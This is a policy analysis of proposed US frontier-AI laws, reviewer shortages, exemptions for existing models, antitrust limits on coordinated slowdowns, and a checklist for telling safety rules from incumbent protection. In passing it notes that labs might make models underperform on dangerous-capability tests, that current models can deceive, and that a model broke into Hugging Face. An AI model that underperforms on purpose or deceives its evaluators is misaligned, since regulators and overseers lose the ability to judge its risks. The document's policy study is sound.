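Foreign labs remain hard to regulate, whatever triggers a review. A government can make review a condition of selling a model in its market, but it can't inspect a lab abroad without the host country's help. Kinský expects Chinese labs to lose some Western customers and public contracts under stricter Western standards but to keep operating, because China has enough money, talent and demand to support its own industry. Downloadable models are even harder to control, since blocking sales doesn't remove the copies people already have.

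### Who falls outside the FRONTIER Act's top tier

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, has three tiers. The lowest covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. "Large" developers also have, over the previous 36 months, total revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion. For "very large" developers, the thresholds over the same period are revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office explains that the figures include affiliated companies and that each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it.

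The Canary Institute estimates that the top tier contains roughly five companies. The labs used here to show how the tests work are invented, and all are above the compute threshold.

| Lab | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier | Compulsory outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, an established lab | $30 billion | $60 billion | Very large | Yearly compliance audit, plus an adequacy assessment at least every six months |
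| B, rich but with no product | $0 | $12 billion | Lowest | None |
| C, growing fast | $4.5 billion | $15 billion | Large | Yearly compliance audit |
| D, small and efficient | $400 million | $900 million | Lowest | None |

Lab B could build the most capable model in the world without any outsider having to examine it. The Canary Institute welcomes the lowest tier as a fix for the Ilya loophole because that tier has no revenue test, but the tier would require very little of lab B. The lab would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it would have to publish a report on a model only when it made the model available to others.

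Lab C may already earn $3.5 billion a year and still miss the top tier, because the 36-month total includes the years before it grew rapidly. In that case, nobody would have to review whether its framework was adequate.

The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order against any of the four labs. But the Canary Institute points out that only the top tier's reviewers must tell the secretary about an imminent danger. The secretary might therefore hear about a problem at lab B only after an incident.

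Dropping the revenue test from the top tier would bring in labs B and C but not lab D, which only a capability test would catch. The thresholds would also be hard to correct later, because the bill would let officials raise them but not lower them. Officials would have to consider advances in efficiency when reviewing the thresholds, yet these are mostly a reason to lower the compute threshold. The Canary Institute wants officials to have the power to lower it.

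Trahan's revision may change some of this. She had released a summary but no bill text when Broadband Breakfast published *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) on 26 November.

### The queue for reviewers

A rule with sensible thresholds can still shut out newcomers if they can't find anyone to review them. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an essay in the newsletter amuse on X, compares this with bridge inspections in a city where only three firms qualify, getting an appointment takes nine months, and an engineer whose design fails never learns why.

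Reviewers are in short supply. Business Standard reports that METR had about 35 employees in September, although it was offering salaries of up to $503,000. Covering five labs with teams the size of METR's group at Anthropic would take 30 people, nearly all of that staff.

If three qualified organisations could each complete four full reviews a year, they could do 12 in total. Five established labs needing two each would use ten, leaving two a year for newcomers. If there were six newcomers, the last would wait until the third year. This would happen even if the law treated every lab identically, because only the established labs would have standing contracts with reviewers.

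The harm from the wait depends on what the law forbids in the meantime. The essay concedes that a garage lab would not need a licensed reviewer under the FRONTIER Act, and the bill doesn't make labs pass an assessment before releasing a model. The criticism applies better to Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release. A newcomer with $90 million that spends $10 million a month would run out of money by the end of a nine-month wait for approval, while an established lab could pay its bills by selling a model it had already released.

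Even so, the FRONTIER Act's deadlines favour established labs. Labs already in the top tier would have a year to hire a licensed organisation, starting when the Commerce Department first licensed one with room for a client. A lab that entered the tier later would have only 90 days. If the department licensed no organisations, no lab would ever have to hire one. That could happen, since the bill provides no money for the new licensing office, according to the Canary Institute. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* adds that the commerce secretary could appoint the office's head without Senate confirmation.

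A lab that enters the middle tier would also have 90 days to hire a compliance auditor. If no competent auditor would take the lab on for nine months, it would miss the deadline by about six months. At the maximum fine of $1 million a day, it could owe about $180 million, possibly more than three years of its revenue. A court would be unlikely to impose that fine on a lab that had tried every auditor, but the bill should make a documented shortage of auditors a defence.

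The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that the bill would benefit from the greater capacity of private specialists and competition between them. A guaranteed market should attract new firms, and accountants could take over much of the compliance work. But people who can find hidden problems in a frontier model will probably stay scarce for longer, as METR's hiring difficulties suggest.

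### Remedies and what they cost

The FRONTIER Act's duties rise mostly with a company's size. They could rise with risk instead, as Kinský recommends. A lab whose model scored low on a dangerous-capability test would publish a framework and report incidents. A higher score would add a yearly compliance audit, and a model near a danger threshold would need a full adequacy review. This would spare most small labs the largest expense, but regulators would have to test more companies, and labs would have a reason to make their models underperform on these tests.

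Subsidies could cover the remaining cost. If each lab paid 0.2% of its revenue for the hypothetical $10 million review, the lab earning $50 million would pay $100,000 and a common fund would pay the other $9.9 million. For ten such labs, the fund would need $99 million a year. Five labs with revenue of $20 billion each would together contribute $200 million at the same rate, enough to cover their own reviews and the subsidies. Established labs would object to paying for their competitors' reviews, and the objection would be fair if the money supported reckless start-ups. The bigger problem is that subsidies would increase demand for reviews without adding reviewers, so part of the fund should pay to train more of them.

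Shared test suites would save reviewers' time. Newcomers could take the same basic tests for biological weapons or cyberattack risks instead of paying someone to design them, and the results would be easier to compare. Part of the suite would have to stay secret and change often. But a shared suite could subject an unusual new model to tests that suit only the established labs' products. A useful safeguard, suggested by amuse on X, is to specify what an assessment must establish and let reviewers show that another method establishes it.

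The same essay proposes letting labs take valid evidence from one reviewer to another. A lab could then leave a slow or unreasonable reviewer without repeating a year's work. The new reviewer should repeat a sample of the tests, because otherwise a lab could pass an easy review at one firm and have a more respected firm endorse the result.

Decision deadlines would help only if the law also specified what happens when reviewers miss one. Automatic approval could let a dangerous model through because reviewers were too busy to assess it, and the Institute for Security and Technology has warned of a similar risk with government testing. If the default were refusal, newcomers would be kept out whenever reviewers were short-staffed.

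A better default would depend on the result of the short standard test. If a model did poorly on dangerous tasks, the lab could release it when the deadline passed. If it did well on them, the lab would have to wait, but a government institute would take over the review and the original reviewer would lose its fee. Some labs could meanwhile offer the model to a few monitored customers, but this wouldn't work for downloadable models because nobody can withdraw them if the review goes badly.

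Written reasons take little effort to provide and make an appeal possible. The FRONTIER Act does fairly well on this point, because reviewers would have to list the weaknesses they found and recommend corrections. A lab in the top tier would therefore know what to fix, unlike the engineer in the essay. The lab could reply within 14 days. It couldn't demand a second reviewer, though the Commerce Department could order a repeat assessment. One second opinion per review seems reasonable, with the lab paying if the second reviewer upholds the finding. An unlimited right would let rich labs take up too much of the few available reviewers' time.

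The bill is less fair to a lab that receives an emergency order. The commerce secretary's first order could last 45 days, and a lab that asked for a hearing on the first day might wait 30 days for a decision. Until the secretary issued a final order, courts could review the first one only on constitutional grounds. If the first order expired without a final one, a court might never review it.

For a lab spending $10 million a month, a 45-day wait would cost $15 million, and the X account amuse warns that investors and engineers might leave before it ends. A judge could examine the evidence within ten days while the order stayed in force. The judge would sometimes have to decide a technical question in a hurry, but 45 days is too long for a small company to wait.

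The Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, would also report to Congress each year on the number and capacity of licensed reviewers and any barriers to entering the market. amuse on X calls this useful but late, and wants published waiting times and new capacity before the duties begin. The first report could arrive a year after the bill became law, which is also the deadline for existing large developers to hire their compliance auditors.

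The report also wouldn't have to cover those auditors, because they need no licence. A growing lab in the middle tier could face a long queue that the official figures didn't show. Regulators should measure waiting times for both kinds of reviewer every few months, and extend newcomers' deadlines when the wait gets too long. Labs with dangerous models should get the first available reviewers instead of an extension.

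### Could established labs escape?

Exemptions for existing products nearly always help incumbents, since newcomers have none. The FRONTIER Act would avoid the worst version of this by requiring a large developer's safety framework to cover all its frontier models, including old ones. Adequacy assessments would also cover models the developer uses only internally.

A lab would have to publish a report on a model only when it released a new model or made a "substantial modification" to an existing one, so models already on sale could stay on sale without a report. An established lab could keep making small improvements to an old model and argue that none was substantial, while a newcomer's first release would always need a report. Releasing a model's weights would count as substantial, so a lab could not release an old model's weights without a report. Officials would write criteria for the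 other cases, and they should count small changes together.

American air pollution law shows how long disputes over exemptions can last. In the 1970s Congress exempted existing power plants from standards for new ones unless their owners made major modifications. Decades later, the government was still suing utilities over whether large repairs were routine maintenance. AI labs replace their models much faster than utilities replace power plants, so an exemption for old models would matter less each year. A fixed end date would still be safer. The EU, for example, gave general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 two years to comply.

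Internal models are a bigger loophole because labs often use their most capable models internally before selling them. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require covered companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, are offered to others, and brought in at least $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

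Those conditions would not cover the model that broke into Hugging Face, even though Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. OpenAI had not released the model, and the bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Depending on how regulators define a system, even a best-selling model could be exempt during its first year because it would have no revenue from the year before.

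Rules on internal use would have to apply before a lab had any sales, as Amodei's principles do. He proposes a wait before a new model helps build its successor. If the wait applied only to models above a capability threshold, it would mainly affect the leading labs. A newcomer still catching up could keep working until its own model reached the threshold.

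## How can a real safety requirement be told from one that protects existing products?

Labs that build the most capable models can profit from a wait that applies only to those models, even though it seems bound to hurt them. They keep selling their current models in the meantime. So when a leading lab calls for slower progress, outsiders need a way to judge the proposed rule without guessing at the lab's motives.

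### How a slowdown can pay

A lab has already paid to train a model by the time it sells it, so the remaining costs are mainly running the model and finding customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. After also paying for partner fees and marketing, it kept an estimated 66 cents of each dollar of revenue. Computing for training, research and internal use cost at least another $5.9 billion.

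Models also go out of date quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from model versions released in the previous six months, according to a disclosure quoted in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1*. Competition forces a lab to replace models that still earn well, and if every lab released new models less often, each model would earn for longer.

In an invented example, a lab's current model brings in $1 billion a month. Running and selling the model costs $340 million, leaving $660 million, about the same proportion as at Anthropic. To keep its customers, the lab must spend $3 billion on a new model every six months. It has $3.96 billion left over six months before that expense and $960 million after it, or $160 million a month.

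Suppose a rule makes every lab wait eight months between models instead of six, and monthly sales stay the same. The lab now earns $5.28 billion before it has to spend the next $3 billion, which leaves $2.28 billion, or $285 million a month. Its monthly profit has risen by more than three quarters, although its customers are getting nothing better.

The result is very different under other assumptions:

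| What happens during the two-month delay | Effect on the invented lab |
|---|---|
| Every lab waits, and sales and prices stay the same | Monthly profit rises from $160 million to $285 million |
| The leading labs wait, but cheaper open models force this lab to charge 20% less throughout the eight months | Monthly profit falls to $85 million |
| The lab waits alone and loses 30% of its sales to a rival's new model | It earns about $400 million less over the two months |
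| The lab has to hold back a finished model that would have raised its sales by 60% | It earns about $790 million less, and the rival it was about to overtake keeps those customers |

The last two rows leave out anything the lab saves by starting its next model later. Even so, the same delay can help a lab while it is ahead and hurt it a few months later, when it is behind and about to catch up. A lab may therefore change its mind about a rule because its competitive position has changed.

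The second row shows why a lab that hopes to profit from a slowdown might also want limits on open models, whose weights anyone can download. These models put pressure on closed labs' prices. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that open models trail closed ones by only about four months, and that the Chinese company Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20% in September.

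The example assumes that a lab can postpone the cost of development. In practice, labs rent much of their computing power years ahead and must pay for it whether or not they are training a model. But Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it can supply, so if it paused training, it could probably use some of the idle chips to sell more use of its current models.

Delays have also set Anthropic back. In a post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei says that holding back its Mythos model from February to June probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of the work of building better AI. If so, a speed limit on that work would restrict what Anthropic's business plan depends on.

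### Amodei's case and his critics

Amodei wants to slow model development because he thinks researchers can now use the extra time well. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Today's models can do both, so researchers can study how they go wrong. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs spent it on alignment. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, he doesn't want to stop training altogether, and he would let democracies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

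In August, Amodei responded on X to the charge of regulatory capture, meaning that Anthropic was bending the rules in its own favour. He said the company tries to propose rules that slow down frontier labs and help their smaller competitors. His example was California's SB 53, whose main duties don't apply to companies with revenue below $500 million. His preferred form of pacing would restrain only the very best models and let everyone else, including developers of open models, catch up. A law that really did this would be a poor way to protect the leading lab.

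Max von Thun, Europe director at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, accepts that many people in the industry sincerely hold these views about safety. But he notes that the labs have little to protect them from cheaper competitors just as they are trying to sell shares to the public. He warns in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* against letting them form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, believes the labs' concerns are partly genuine, but she calls the timing of the request for pacing "very suspicious" because Chinese open models were undercutting American ones.

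The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* had already argued that heavier regulation would entrench Anthropic at its competitors' expense. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the Chinese state newspaper China Daily compared Amodei's plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

The blog Tech Trenches finds the timing of Amodei's essays on pacing suspicious. He published the first ten days before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and the second eleven days after its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay to its next model made headlines, although index funds also had to buy them that day. The blog admits it can't prove anyone planned this. The timing is weak evidence, because Anthropic had so many launches and funding events in 2026 that an essay in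 almost any month would have come close to one.

The disagreement over who would have to slow down matters more. Tech Trenches says the law would cover labs at or near the frontier, so a challenger would face the same requirements with much less money. Amodei says it would leave challengers free to catch up. If the law covers a lab three months behind the leader, that lab may have to wait just when it has a chance to catch up. If the law doesn't cover that lab, the leader could lose much of its advantage. Nobody can settle this until a bill defines "near".

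Anthropic's conduct is better evidence than its essays. In September, Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) fairly objected that Anthropic had promised only to let outsiders watch it, while any real slowdown depended on other companies. But its later six-week delay in training a new model did not depend on them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial, given that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

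Delaying when competitors don't is usually expensive, so this delay is some evidence that Amodei is sincere. But it was partly meant to protect the new model's weights from theft, and a careful company might have delayed training just to protect such valuable property. The company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month to prevent theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

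### Could the labs legally agree to slow down?

In the second step of Amodei's September plan, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to supply less, so Amodei asked the US government to take part in such talks or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Sam Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

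The legal problem is serious. American courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually among them, and a joint pause looks a lot like one. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains how the risk depends on the design:

- If each lab decides for itself to pause, there is little risk, because there is no agreement.
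- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one lab's failed test could still stop a competitor's work.
- If the labs sign a formal pact, the risk is greatest.

A dependable pause needs firm commitments, ways to check them and consequences for breaking them. Unfortunately, these are also the best evidence that the labs made an agreement.

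Courts may not accept safety as a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored agreement to pause AI development, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in the agreement. But a lab that relied on this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

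Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. They hope to represent paying customers across the United States. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement, largely through their public replies to the essay, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

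The plaintiffs object to a private deal, not to a lab deciding on its own to slow down (Huamani, 2026) or to the companies asking the government for regulation (*Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, Fortune, 2026).

The public evidence of such a deal looks thin. Several executives said they agreed with an essay, but their companies kept releasing models afterward. Still, the plaintiffs make a sensible distinction between public rules and private agreements, because customers and smaller labs can argue against a speed limit on AI development if Congress debates it, but not if the leading labs settle it in a private meeting.

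Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, since a company that obeys a legal duty to stop isn't conspiring with anyone. Congress is unlikely to pass one soon, so Felstead also suggests that the antitrust agencies publish guidance on cooperation over safety. Critics cited by Kinský reply that companies can already work together to protect users, and that the law only stops them from agreeing on terms that shut out cheaper competitors. Both sides may be right, because a lab's lawyers can still advise against cooperation that a court would probably allow. Felstead's earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint safety tests and information sharing.

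A waiver for those purposes seems reasonable if it has an end date and officials attend the meetings. It should cover incidents, test methods and security threats, but not prices, release dates or who may enter the market. Limits on the pace of development should come from a law, because they affect everyone's products.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked for the Federal Trade Commission, described how people with honest motives and people with selfish ones can support the same rule. Some American towns banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it too, because it closed their legal competitors for a day. We can't judge whether the ban reduced drunkenness from the fact that bootleggers profited from it.

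A rule can be very good even if it enriches its supporters. DuPont, the largest producer of the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer, came to support international limits on them in the 1980s, when it expected to sell the substitutes. The limits worked, and the ozone layer is recovering.

Self-interest is more likely to show in the details of a rule. In 1977 Congress changed the air pollution standards for new coal-fired power plants. The regulations that followed required nearly all new plants to have scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, and mining interests in the eastern states wanted to keep selling their high-sulphur coal. Sulphur pollution was a real danger, but the scrubber rule also protected sales of high-sulphur coal. A simple limit on emissions would have let plants switch to cleaner coal, often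 at a lower cost.

The same could happen with AI. Von Thun and Loke may be right that the labs have commercial reasons to want pacing, and Amodei may also be right that models are improving too fast for anyone to check them properly. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is relevant to Amodei's claim whatever Anthropic hopes to gain. The commercial motive is a good reason to read the rule's exemptions and thresholds carefully, but not to reject the rule.

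### How courts and trade panels handle the same problem

The American antitrust case *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* involved a similar mixture of motives. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, writes an electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members were due to vote on a proposal to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel pipes for wiring, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. The companies paid more than $100,000 in fees and expenses, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

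Indian Head, which made plastic pipes, sued. The jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly because it genuinely believed plastic was unsafe. But it found that Allied had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that Allied was not immune from antitrust law, although companies generally are when they lobby legislators. The Court accepted that private safety standards can benefit everyone if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps companies with a stake in the result from biasing it.

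The case is a warning for any private standards body that the leading labs fund. Allied was held liable despite its sincere belief and correct procedure, because companies with a product to protect had controlled the vote.

A country that keeps out a foreign product on safety grounds may be responding to a real danger or using safety as an excuse. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a technical regulation must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, taking into account the risks of not achieving it. Countries must also drop a regulation if the problem disappears or if a less restrictive measure could deal with the problem. Where appropriate, they should specify a product's required performance rather than its design.

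In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with most added flavours, including clove, to discourage young people from smoking, but it exempted menthol. Most clove cigarettes on the American market came from Indonesia, while nearly all the menthol ones were American. A WTO panel rejected Indonesia's claim that the ban was more restrictive than necessary, but found that the menthol exemption discriminated against Indonesian products. The WTO's Appellate Body upheld the discrimination finding in 2012. The ban served a genuine health aim, but the United States had spared its own industry.

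### A checklist

The following six tests combine the antitrust and trade rules with the arguments over pacing. No court or agency uses them in this form.

| Test | What a safety requirement should have | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Named harm | A specific kind of damage that the rule would make less likely | A general appeal to responsible development |
| Trigger tied to evidence | A test result or incident that brings the rule into effect | A trigger based on who made the model or how they sell it |
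| The proposer's own models | The same test for its current products and internal models | An exemption for anything already on sale |
| Exit condition | A date or finding that ends the restriction | It lasts until the labs feel ready |
| No milder alternative | A reason why a less restrictive measure would leave too much risk | Nobody considered one |
| A decision-maker who does not gain | Someone without a stake in any lab decides | The leading labs decide who passes |

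A rule that fails one of the six tests may only need an amendment. Even if it passes them all, it could still rest on a mistaken view of the danger. The milder alternative must also offer similar protection, because otherwise a lab could defeat any requirement by proposing a weaker one.

Here is how the checklist applies to three proposals:

| Test | Common speed limit | 30-day review before release | Ban on powerful open models |
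|---|---|---|---|
| Named harm | Yes: AI improving faster than people can check it | Yes, if reviewers test for stated dangers | Yes: users can remove the safeguards |
| Evidence | Partly: a large gain in ability, with no agreed measure | Partly: release triggers the review, whatever the danger | No, if being open is enough to trigger it |
| Own models | Yes for new internal models; older ones are unaffected | Not models already on sale or used only internally | No, if the proposer sells only closed models |
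| Exit | Each wait ends, unless an agency extends it | Yes, if the lab can release after a good result | None, unless the law adds one |
| Milder alternative | Possibly: a wait that ends once testing is complete | Yes: a short test, with 30 days only if it finds danger | Yes: test each model first |
| Decision-maker | Good if an agency decides, bad if the labs do | Depends on who runs the review body | Bad if makers of closed models set the tests |

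Amodei's speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build its successor. An agency could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026). If a lab finished such a model every 180 days, a 60-day wait would keep the newest model out of work on its successor for a third of the time, a 90-day wait for half, and Anthropic's own 14-day trial for about 8%. Researchers could still use older models, so the work would slow down by less than these fractions.

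With the wait on research alone, a lab could still sell its new model immediately while everyone's next models took longer to arrive, which is the profitable case in the invented example. But the wait would also give researchers time to study a new model before it influenced the next one, which addresses the danger Amodei describes. As a law, the rule mostly passes the checklist, but to pass fully it needs a published measure of "much more capable", a deadline for any extension and a date when Congress must renew it. As a private agreement between labs, it would fail the last test.

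The 30-day review resembles Demis Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded standards body. It has the clearest end point, but it would miss dangerous work inside a lab and protect labs whose products are already on sale. In the invented example, a 30-day delay would cost the lab that was about to overtake its rival roughly $400 million, and the rival would keep the customers for another month. Applying the same tests to the strongest models already on sale would remove much of the rival's advantage. The delay may be worth the cost for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but not for a minor update.

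A blanket ban on open models does worst on the checklist, even though the danger it addresses is real. Once a lab publishes a model's weights, other people can remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that this lets the model answer questions it would have refused, but doesn't make it more capable. Flick thinks the likely harm outweighs the benefit to security researchers.

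A fair rule would start from what a particular model can do. If testers can get the same dangerous help from a closed model with a few simple tricks, stopping only the open one would protect sales more than the public. A limit is easier to justify if the open model gives much more help. Amodei argued in August that the government should test open models as they approach the frontier, which is much better than banning them all. Delaying a release might be enough for some cyber risks, since companies could use the time to repair the flaws a model could exploit, but it wouldn't be enough for a model that explained how to make a virus more dangerous.

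### What a reviewer with deep access could check

A reviewer can't know Amodei's motives but could check whether Anthropic is doing what it promised. Amodei expects embedded evaluators to check such things "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He also concedes that Anthropic still chooses what its own reports include and leave out (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

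Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify Anthropic's six-week delay, because they didn't see the original November date and won't see training begin. Embedded reviewers could look for plans and chip reservations from before the announcement. They could also ask what improvements Anthropic requires before it starts training in January, and whether it wrote those requirements down in advance. If it didn't, the company could start whenever the delay became too expensive and say that it was ready.

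It is harder to check whether the extra time goes to safety work. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and is reviewing its training data and reinforcement learning tasks. A reviewer could interview some of the reassigned staff after two months to find out what they are working on. Records of computing power would be even more useful, because a lab could move 100 researchers to safety and still give them very few chips. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its computing power between training, research and customers, and it dropped METR's planned check of how much went to safety. Reinstating that check would be the most direct way to answer the question.

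To check the 14-day wait, the reviewer would need a log of every research job that used the new model. Anthropic exempts security and safety work, but some of that work also makes models more capable. For example, a better system for grading a model's answers could both discourage cheating and make training more effective. The reviewer could examine a sample of the exempt jobs and publish how many also helped make future models more capable.

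The reviewer could also compare the drafts of a proposed rule. If safety staff wanted it to cover current products, but a draft written after a meeting about revenue exempted them, the lab should explain the change. There might be an innocent explanation, such as a test that doesn't work on older models. A forecast that the rule would raise profits is weak evidence by itself, since any competent company would calculate the effect of a new law.

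Finally, the reviewer could run the proposed test on the lab's own models. Suppose a lab wants to ban the release of any model whose safeguards an expert can defeat in less than ten hours, and the reviewer's expert defeats the safeguards of the lab's best-selling model in six. The lab could repair or withdraw the model, which would show that it was willing to follow its own rule at its own expense. If it instead asked to exempt models already on sale, the rule would keep a competitor's equally safe new model off the market while the lab went on selling its own.
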